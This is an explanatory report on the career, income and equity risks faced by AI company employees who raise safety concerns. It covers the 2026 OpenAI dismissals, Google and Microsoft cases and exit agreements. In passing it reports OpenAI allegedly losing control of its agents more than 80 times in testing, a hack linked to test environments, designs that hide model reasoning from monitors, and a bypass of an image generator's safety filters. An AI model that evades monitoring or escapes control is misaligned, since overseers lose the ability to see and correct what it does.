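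Employees tend to take a complaint further when their employer doesn't address it, which can turn an ordinary complaint into a dispute involving the government. The employees whom Dey and colleagues studied said that their firms mostly ignored the issue, tried to cover it up in 10% of cases, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. These figures come from people who ended up in court, so they leave out everyone whose employer listened.

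Retaliation can also lead employees to report wrongdoing outside the company. An employee with a promising career has a lot to lose by calling a regulator, but has less to lose and more reason to be angry once the company has taken away interesting projects or the job itself. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful dismissal suits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, but couldn't tell whether the companies had fired these employees for reporting internally or the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired.

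In Rothschild's sample, 69% of people who reported internally lost their jobs, compared with 84% of those who went outside the company. External reporting may have caused some of the difference, since it can do more damage and feel more like betrayal. But people who went outside had often been in conflict with their employer for longer, and some may have lost their jobs before they spoke to anyone external. An external report therefore probably adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk. Internal reporting was already dangerous for the people in her sample, so A can't assume that it is safe.

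### What happens over the following years

Employers seldom dismiss whistleblowers immediately after they report wrongdoing. C. Fred Alford, a political theorist, sat in on a support group for whistleblowers while writing *Whistleblowers: Broken Lives and Organizational Power* (2001). He argued that organisations try to separate the punishment from the report. Managers move the employee to a worse office, take away meaningful work and leave them out of meetings. Colleagues notice and keep their distance. The strain makes the employee's work worse, the next appraisal records the decline, and the company eventually dismisses someone who looks like a poor performer. This makes it harder to prove in court that the report led to the dismissal.

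Employers may also denounce whistleblowers as mentally unstable, according to work by Kate Kenny and colleagues cited in Oelrich's review. The accusation is hard to answer because people under this pressure often do become ill. In Rothschild's sample, 84% reported severe depression or anxiety, 69% a decline in physical health and 53% damage to their family relationships. Beri and Baker cite a lower figure from a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers had stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Employees may understandably worry that the company will use their treatment against them, but that is a bad reason to go without it.

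Some whistleblowers never return to their profession. Alford's typical whistleblower was an engineer in his fifties, divorced and in debt to his lawyers, who now worked behind a shop counter. The lawyer of James Bingham, who exposed accounting problems at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". Dyck and colleagues report that many of the whistleblowers they studied had to change industry, and often town, to escape harassment.

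Larger samples suggest that these outcomes are not typical. Dey and colleagues located the online career profiles of 89 whistleblowers. On average, they had started a new job within about a year. The new job was as good as the old one or better for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% had become self-employed. About eight years after filing their lawsuits, 42% were working in a different industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile online, so outcomes for whistleblowers overall are probably somewhat worse.

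The same researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, and compared whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same firm. By this measure, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap persisted ten years after the lawsuit. Divorce and bankruptcy were no more common among the whistleblowers. However, a whistleblower who kept the house and emptied a retirement account would appear to have lost nothing. The estimate also fits A and B poorly because most of what they would lose is equity, which neighbourhood incomes don't reflect.

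Reporting also takes a great deal of time. For *The Costs and Labour of Whistleblowing* (2023), Kenny and Marianna Fotaki surveyed whistleblowers about what followed their disclosures. People who left their jobs could lose both the money and the time they needed to rebuild a livelihood, while their legal and medical bills grew. Kenny and Fotaki describe whistleblowing as unpaid labour, which seems apt because whistleblowers have to organise documents, explain technical details to lawyers and investigators, and answer the company's accusations. A dismissed engineer who spends 15 hours a week on this for a year works nearly 800 hours, just when they most need to look for a job.

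### A range for Employee A and Employee B

The formula uses the chance of dismissal, which is lower than the chance of retaliation. Among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers who suffered retaliation, roughly 35–45% lost their jobs unjustly. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, the share was a little over 40%. Multiplying the survey rates of retaliation by two fifths therefore gives a reasonable guess at the rates of dismissal.

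The ranges below apply if the company knows who made the report, A reports to the board and then to an outside body, and B reports only to somebody senior.

| | Any retaliation | Dismissal or forced resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Employee A | 40–80% | 15–60% |
| Employee B | 25–65% | 10–50% |

A's low figure is based on recent surveys in which somewhat more than 40% of people who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Two fifths of 40% is 16%, or about 15%. The high figure of 60% is about halfway between the roughly one third of False Claims Act whistleblowers who said they were fired and the 84% of Rothschild's external reporters who lost their jobs. The earlier placeholder of 50% was therefore plausible, but towards the pessimistic end.

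B's low figure is the older survey rate of 22%, rounded up because the danger is serious and its discovery would be embarrassing. The high figure is halfway between the same third and the 69% of Rothschild's internal reporters who lost their jobs. B's range is lower only because B makes a smaller report. If both employees made the same report, B would probably be in more danger. B has been at the company for 18 months, so the company would lose less by dismissing B, and B is easier to frighten because B's visa depends on the job.

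With the other placeholders unchanged, A's expected loss would be between $384,000 and $1.54 million. B's expected loss would be between $160,000 and $800,000 in unvested equity, not counting wages or the cost of leaving the country.

These ranges are rough guesses, because data from other industries can't support anything more precise. Most of the people in the company studies reported fraud, which is plainly illegal, whereas A and B would be reporting a danger that may break no law. Many of the cases are also decades old. AI researchers are in unusually high demand, which may make a company reluctant to lose one and makes it easier for them to find another job. But Beri and Baker point out that the AI industry is relatively tight-knit, so a dispute at one company could quickly become known at the others. Nobody has yet surveyed a large sample of AI employees who reported a safety concern.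 Until somebody does, whether A should put the chance of dismissal nearer 15% or 60% will depend mostly on what A knows about the managers involved.

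## What has happened to AI company employees who raised concerns

There is no survey of AI employees, so the evidence consists of about a dozen individual cases at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. In most of the disputed cases, both sides agree that the employee raised a concern and later lost their job, but the company says it dismissed them for another reason.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

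In the best-documented case, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Their main concern was that companies might lose the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is misbehaving. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-written by Wang, that urged companies to preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies began discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing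 less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy that left out the company's secrets.

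Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face hack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. It hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang wanted AI development to slow down and coined the term "pacing" for this, according to the three researchers' letter, as reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

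On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of being behind the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set these chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

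Korbak, Balesni and Wang each report being given a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express reproduced. Balesni says managers told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once had access for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself.

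A week after the dismissals, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers talk openly with other safety researchers, and to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors. Balesni separately wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

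OpenAI replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its research leaders wrote in the statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that they forgave mistakes made in good faith. They agreed with the letter about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, again without giving details.

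### How strong each side's account is

The researchers' account is plausible because they had spent months pressing managers on a commercially sensitive subject, and two of them say OpenAI cited their contact with safety organisations as a reason for dismissing them. If OpenAI did not object to Wang having access to the inbox, it is unclear what it did object to, although it might have been something she did with that access.

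OpenAI's account is plausible too. The Information had published what looked like a secret about a model's design, and a company would investigate that regardless of who had criticized it. Anthropic, which gave METR staff "employee-like access" in October, also told its employees not to share model architectures with them because it thought the risk of a leak was high. OpenAI's security staff questioned people besides the three, though it is not known who they were or what happened to them. OpenAI didn't cut off outside evaluators after the dismissals, as the researchers had feared it would. It ran a pilot that embedded people from METR and Redwood, though METR said the company had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

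Once a message has disappeared, neither the company nor the employee can easily prove whether it contained a secret. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that using Signal, which it had not approved, was not the only reason for the dismissals.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have followed that summer's working norms while breaking a written policy that nobody had enforced until the leak. Balesni has said that part of him hopes it was just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

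The three may not have been whistleblowers. Near and Miceli's definition covers someone who discloses a practice they think illegitimate, but not someone who only argues for a better research plan. Balesni's proposal looks more like an argument of that kind, while Korbak's complaint about METR's access is closer to a disclosure. Neither claims to have given outsiders anything without permission. If their account is right, OpenAI punished them for ordinary safety work, which is more worrying for their colleagues than punishment for a leak would be.

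### The political and legal response

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested that Altman promise not to fire people who share safety information.

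Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This situation is close to that of Employees A and B, and the internal warning apparently did not prevent the harm. Nothing in the lawmakers' account suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees.

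Casar's group asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any. The lawmakers could not compel a response because their party, the Democrats, was in the minority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas.

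California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety and accountability. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation. The opening paragraphs quote a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI as evidence of the danger, but do not discuss how OpenAI treats employees who give such warnings.

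California is suing OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had investigated openly and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

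If California proves that OpenAI monitored its models badly, that will support the two employees who reportedly said so in advance, but it won't establish why the company dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang, since an employee can be right about a danger and still lose the job for an unrelated reason. A lawsuit by the researchers would test OpenAI's explanation most directly, but none of the three appears to have filed one as of early December 2026.

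### Other dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and Izmailov had also spent time on it. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. It also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman the previous November. This suggests another possible motive, internal politics, which would be unrelated to leaks or safety.

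In June 2024, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with members of the board. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he considered harmless. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with many of his claims. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, presents the story as what happened "at least according to Leopold". Izmailov is not known to have raised a concern, so his case may not belong in this record.

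In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. According to The Wall Street Journal, the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation completely false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Outsiders can't judge such an accusation without the complaint and the evidence behind it, which a company has good reasons to keep private.

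### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020, and she and the company disagree about whether she was dismissed. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and had written a paper with several colleagues about the risks of large language models. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group to criticise how the company treated women and minority staff.

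Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation immediately, and said her email to the group was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had caused, but did not say the decision was wrong.

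Two months later, Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell. She had publicly criticised the company's treatment of Gebru and had reportedly used a script to search her own messages for evidence about it. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. If both accounts are accurate, gathering evidence of possible retaliation gave Google its reason to dismiss her. Employee A faces a similar risk with the test results.

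In 2021, Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* about an AI system that could plan the layout of computer chips. Satrajit Chatterjee, who also worked at Google, led a group of colleagues who disputed the results. Google refused to publish their rebuttal, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022, saying only that it had cause. He sued, alleging that Google had fired him for objecting to claims that might mislead a potential customer. Google stood by the paper, and one of its lead authors accused him of having spread misinformation about the work for years. *Nature* reviewed the paper and did not retract it. The review doesn't settle whether Google treated him lawfully, because his belief that the claims were misleading could have been reasonable even if he was wrong about the science.

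Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, kept his job for months after he began raising concerns. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft also used. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI, and then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the tool. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the post, which he did. He then wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

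Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such reports, and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass its safety systems. After the press covered his letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. He still worked there at that point. The demand to delete the post put pressure on him but harmed him much less than dismissal would have.

### Critics who kept their jobs or resigned

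Many employees have criticised AI companies without any known punishment. Neel Nanda signed the "Right to Warn" letter while working at Google DeepMind. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to the company's subpoenas to nonprofit groups and said he might be risking his career. He still worked there months later. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development.

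These people mostly criticised policies without revealing secrets, so their employers had no obvious breach of information rules to punish. Some also had the protection of speaking out as part of a group. Nanda and Achiam are well known in the field, so dismissing either would have attracted attention. Employee B, who has been at the company for 18 months and is on a work visa, has little of this protection.

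Others voiced criticism as they left. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained that his team was struggling for computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Anthropic hired him within weeks. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. In an internal farewell message, he said his research team was under pressure to act as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to sources cited in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

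Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. His letter was more a general warning than a report that somebody could investigate, because it did not accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and objected in The New York Times to advertising in ChatGPT, because users tell it so much about themselves. Her complaint was specific, but it was about a business decision that OpenAI had already announced.

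Sharma, Hitzig, Leike and Cunningham are not known to have suffered any reprisal. But a company has less reason to punish someone who has already left, and fewer ways to do it. Its main remaining leverage is over equity and confidentiality, as Kokotajlo found in 2024. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested.

### Why the motive is so hard to prove

Eight of the people above lost their jobs at OpenAI or Google after raising a concern, if Gebru counts as dismissed and Izmailov is left out. The companies accused five of them (Balesni, Korbak, Wang, Aschenbrenner and Mitchell) of mishandling information.

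This ground is probably so common because a useful safety report contains facts that outsiders don't have, and an AI developer's rules treat most such facts as confidential. If Employee A tells METR that the monitoring fails, A has both warned an outside body and disclosed internal test results. The company can truthfully say that it dismissed A for the disclosure, even though the disclosure was also the warning. A and the company may agree on every fact, and the outcome would then depend on whether the law protects that particular disclosure.

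Disputes over pretext, in which the employee says the employer is using a rule as an excuse, are harder to resolve. One test is whether the company punishes everyone who breaks the rule. If many OpenAI employees used disappearing messages with outsiders and only critics lost their jobs, that would be strong evidence for the researchers. A dismissal soon after a report or an explanation that changes over time can also suggest pretext. But people who raise concerns do sometimes break rules, and a leak investigation may begin soon after a report by coincidence.

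The employer holds most of the evidence, including records of how it treated other rule-breakers and what its managers wrote to one another. A dismissed employee loses access to the company's systems within minutes. Korbak says a guard took his badge and walked him out. What each side has to prove depends on the statute, and some statutes make this easier for employees than others.

A company also has innocent reasons to say little about a dismissal. It may want to respect the employee's privacy, avoid a defamation suit, or avoid revealing which secret leaked. OpenAI's refusal to give details is therefore only weak evidence against it. But the refusal leaves colleagues unsure which conduct to avoid, and Korbak says that some are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators or raise concerns. If he is right, a justified dismissal that the company refuses to explain may discourage reporting about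 as much as retaliation would.

The difficulty of proving a motive lowers Employee A's expected recovery. In the placeholder figures, A had a 25% chance of recovering $1 million after a dismissal. If the chance were 10%, the expected recovery would fall from $100,000 to $40,000, and A's expected loss would rise from $1.28 million to $1.34 million. The change is small because A was never likely to recover most of the loss. A would gain more by not giving the company an easy reason for dismissal, for example by getting written permission before talking to an outside evaluator.

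### Why the cases give no rate

The cases above cannot be used to estimate how often employees who raise concerns are dismissed, because most of these people are known because something dramatic happened to them, as with the famous whistleblowers in other industries. OpenAI says that safety debates take place there every day and are often highly critical, but no outsider has counted how many employees take part or tracked what happens to them afterwards.

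The share of employees who were dismissed depends almost entirely on whom one counts. In the summer of 2026, Wang had signed a letter calling for slower development, apparently the one with more than a thousand signatories. Even if all three dismissed researchers had signed it, they would make up less than 0.3% of the signatories. Among employees whom OpenAI investigated over their private messages with Greenblatt, the share dismissed might be close to 100%. A can't use either figure to estimate the odds for someone who takes a failed test to the board.

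Some punishments never become public. An employee may sign a settlement that forbids talking about it, or may get worse projects and leave quietly for a competitor. The known cases exclude these employees and those whose managers thanked them for raising concerns, and nobody knows which group is larger.

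## What happens to an employee's equity

In the earlier estimate, unvested shares made up $3 million of the $3.45 million that Employee A could expect to lose on dismissal. The actual loss depends on the type of equity A holds, when the next portion vests, and what powers the company reserved in the documents A probably signed on joining.

### From grant to cash

Equity grants commonly vest over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and the rest vesting monthly over the next three. The first year is called a cliff because an employee who leaves even a day before it ends gets none of the grant.

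Employees who leave normally lose any stock options they cannot yet exercise. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and about 8.2 million of them were not yet exercisable at the end of 2025. With shares valued at $17.66 and a fixed purchase price of $1.30, those options were worth roughly $134 million on paper. Few engineers hold nearly as much equity, but many have the same vesting schedule.

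A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the company grants the option. If the fixed price is $40 and the share is now worth $100, the option is worth $60. Once the option vests, the employee can buy the share but still has to pay the $40. People who leave often have about 90 days to do this before their vested options lapse, though some companies allow much longer.

This could cost A a great deal even if the company does nothing beyond the dismissal. Suppose A's $2 million of vested equity is all in options like the one above. A has $150,000 in cash but would need about $1.33 million to buy the shares, plus tax in many cases. At a private company, A couldn't simply sell some of the shares to pay for the rest. The problem is much smaller for people whose fixed price is low. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average fixed price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's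 *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which takes the figure from the company's stock market filing.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a company's promise to give an employee a share for free. Private companies often set a condition besides length of service. Most of Anthropic's RSUs required both four years of service and a stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Until November 2026, an Anthropic employee could have completed the four years and still owned no shares from these units. Someone who leaves a private company after meeting the service condition but before a listing has to check whether they keep the units or lose them.

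For years, OpenAI gave its staff equity in the form of profit participation units, which were a claim on future profits rather than a share of the company. The units vested over time, and employees could sell them when OpenAI arranged a sale, but holders' rights came mainly from contracts that OpenAI had written. OpenAI moved to ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025.

In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer in which selected shareholders, including former employees, sold about 180 million shares for $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in total. An employee who sold 10,000 shares received about $259,000. By late November 10,000 shares were worth about $819,000 on the stock market, so anyone who had missed the sale happened to end up much better off. But they would not have had the sale proceeds in April if they needed to pay a lawyer then.

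Even after a listing, employees usually have to wait through a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages and covers both current and former employees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Eligible staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company's annual results. If A had $2 million of vested shares on these terms, A could have sold $200,000 worth on the first day and could sell another $700,000 worth after the results, but would have to wait longer to sell the remaining $1.1 million.

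Most Anthropic staff will then have to sell through a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. This adds another delay, because the law requires at least 30 days between setting up the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees. Someone who expects a dispute with the company would need to set up a plan well before their money runs out.

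### Where the company can act

| What the company does | What happens to the employee | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the employee | Unvested equity lapses | Unchanged |
| Leaves the employee out of a tender offer | The employee keeps the shares but can't sell them | Loses its force once the shares trade freely |
| Buys the shares back | The employee gets a price set under the contract | Much less common |
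| Cancels vested equity | The employee loses equity already earned | Harder once the shares are in the employee's own account |

Dismissal is by far the simplest of these, because the company doesn't need any special power over the shares. The date can matter a good deal. If A's $3 million vests quarterly over three years, A receives $250,000 on each vesting date, and being dismissed the day before costs A that $250,000. B's $1.6 million, vesting over two and a half years, would bring $160,000 a quarter. An employee who can choose when to report would lose less by reporting just after a vesting date, but a two-month wait is hard to justify if the danger is immediate.

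Exclusion from a tender offer can be hard to challenge, because a private company generally has no duty to arrange a sale and can exclude an employee without cancelling any of their shares. But an employee who has lost their salary can't use shares they aren't allowed to sell to pay a mortgage.

A company's right to buy shares back can cost an employee money even if the company has to pay a fair price, because the price of a private company's shares can be far below what they fetch a few months later. If Anthropic had bought back someone's shares in April at the price in its tender offer, that person would have received less than a third of the shares' market value in late November. Some contracts also allow a company to buy back unvested shares at the price the employee paid, which may be close to nothing.

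Cancelling vested equity is a form of clawback, which means taking back pay that someone has already earned. Plans sometimes allow it when the company dismisses an employee "for cause", meaning for serious misconduct, or when a former employee breaks a confidentiality promise. A company could use either ground against an employee accused of leaking a safety report. The employee's risk therefore depends on the plan's exact wording, especially on who decides what counts as cause and whether the employee can contest the decision. Even if the plan permits the cancellation, a statute may forbid it as retaliation.

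### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the best-known dispute over equity at an AI developer, OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested units of departing employees who refused to sign a general release, or who signed and later broke its terms. The release, an agreement to give up legal claims, also contained secrecy and non-disparagement terms. These barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the Vox reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. AIWI dates the practice to 2017.

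In two cases described by Vox, OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven days, which is hardly enough time to find an employment lawyer, let alone one who understands profit participation units. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money in return for silence, so someone who refuses is no worse off than before. An OpenAI employee who refused could lose several years' pay in equity they had already earned.

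Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting, announced his resignation on the internet forum LessWrong in April 2024 without mentioning the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign it because he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise OpenAI but not disclose its confidential information.

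Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets supplied the dollar figures, which ranged from $1.7 million to nearly $2 million. These estimates are compatible, because the units had no market price and their value depended on which sale or valuation a reporter used. Someone may also have confused the equity with the family's total wealth, since 85% of $2 million is $1.7 million. The evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than $1.7–2 million.

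Vox published its investigation on 17 May. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the company had never taken back anyone's. He called the clause an embarrassing mistake and said he had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release people who had already signed, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

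OpenAI never carried out its threat to take away Kokotajlo's vested units, though for about a month he had good reason to think he had given them up.

Altman's claim not to have known is open to doubt. Business Insider reported that Vox had obtained incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggest he did know. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, but OpenAI had relied on the equity clause with one departing employee after another, so at least some senior people must have understood its purpose. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

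The threat seems to have worked very well until someone refused to sign. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five are publicly known to have said that OpenAI later released them. As far as anyone knows, nobody had lost any units. No AI developer is publicly known to have cancelled the vested equity of someone who raised a safety concern, which is a reason to put A's chance of losing vested shares below the 10% used earlier. Lowering it to 2% would reduce A's expected loss only from $1.28 million to about $1.22 million. A would probably still feel the threat more strongly than that difference suggests, because A already thinks of the vested shares as savings.

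Other employees cannot safely assume they would succeed as Kokotajlo did. He won because a reporter took up the story, the public was outraged, and OpenAI needed to keep recruiting people who might one day leave. An unknown employee in a less striking dispute could not count on any of these. An employee's rights also depend on the equity plan and grant agreement, rather than on Altman's public post. Employees at any AI developer should save copies of their own equity documents before a dispute starts, because they may lose access to them afterwards.

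### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, gave up equity by leaving Anthropic in September 2026, not through any action by the company. He had worked there for four months and needed six for any of his shares to vest, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The loss made him more credible, since people often suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the dangers to make their companies sound powerful.

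What he gave up is not publicly known. If his grant vested evenly over four years, only an eighth would have vested at six months, and he would have had to stay longer to earn the rest. Counting the full grant as the cost of resigning two months early would be misleading.

Jacob Coxon said the money barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. It probably helped that he still held equity in OpenAI, his former employer. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so he was warning about where the industry was heading rather than reporting a practice inside the company, although the headline called him a whistleblower. After 18 months, B would be past a six-month cliff and would keep the $400,000 that had vested.

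The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month minimum before new employees' equity starts to vest. A new employee who reports a concern in the first few months and is dismissed would therefore lose only the equity that had not yet vested.

### Which developers are on the stock market

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | How staff can sell |
|---|---|---|
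| OpenAI | Private | Tender offers |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | On the market, within the lock-up and trading plans |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet shares on the market |
| Meta | Listed | On the market |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | SpaceX shares on the market, once any lock-up allows |

*Anthropic files for IPO*, in Tom's Hardware, notes that SpaceX now owns xAI. Parekh (2026) writes in the industry newsletter *AI* that OpenAI is expected to list in 2027. So of these five, only OpenAI still resembles the private company where A and B work.

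Listed companies have less control than private ones over vested shares. Once Alphabet or Meta has delivered shares to an employee's brokerage account, the employee can sell them to anyone, except in periods around financial results when many technology companies forbid staff to trade. Managers can't stop a dismissed employee from selling. But unvested shares are just as much at risk as at a private company.

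The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes separate figures for its AI researchers, so it is hard to estimate how much a typical researcher there would lose.

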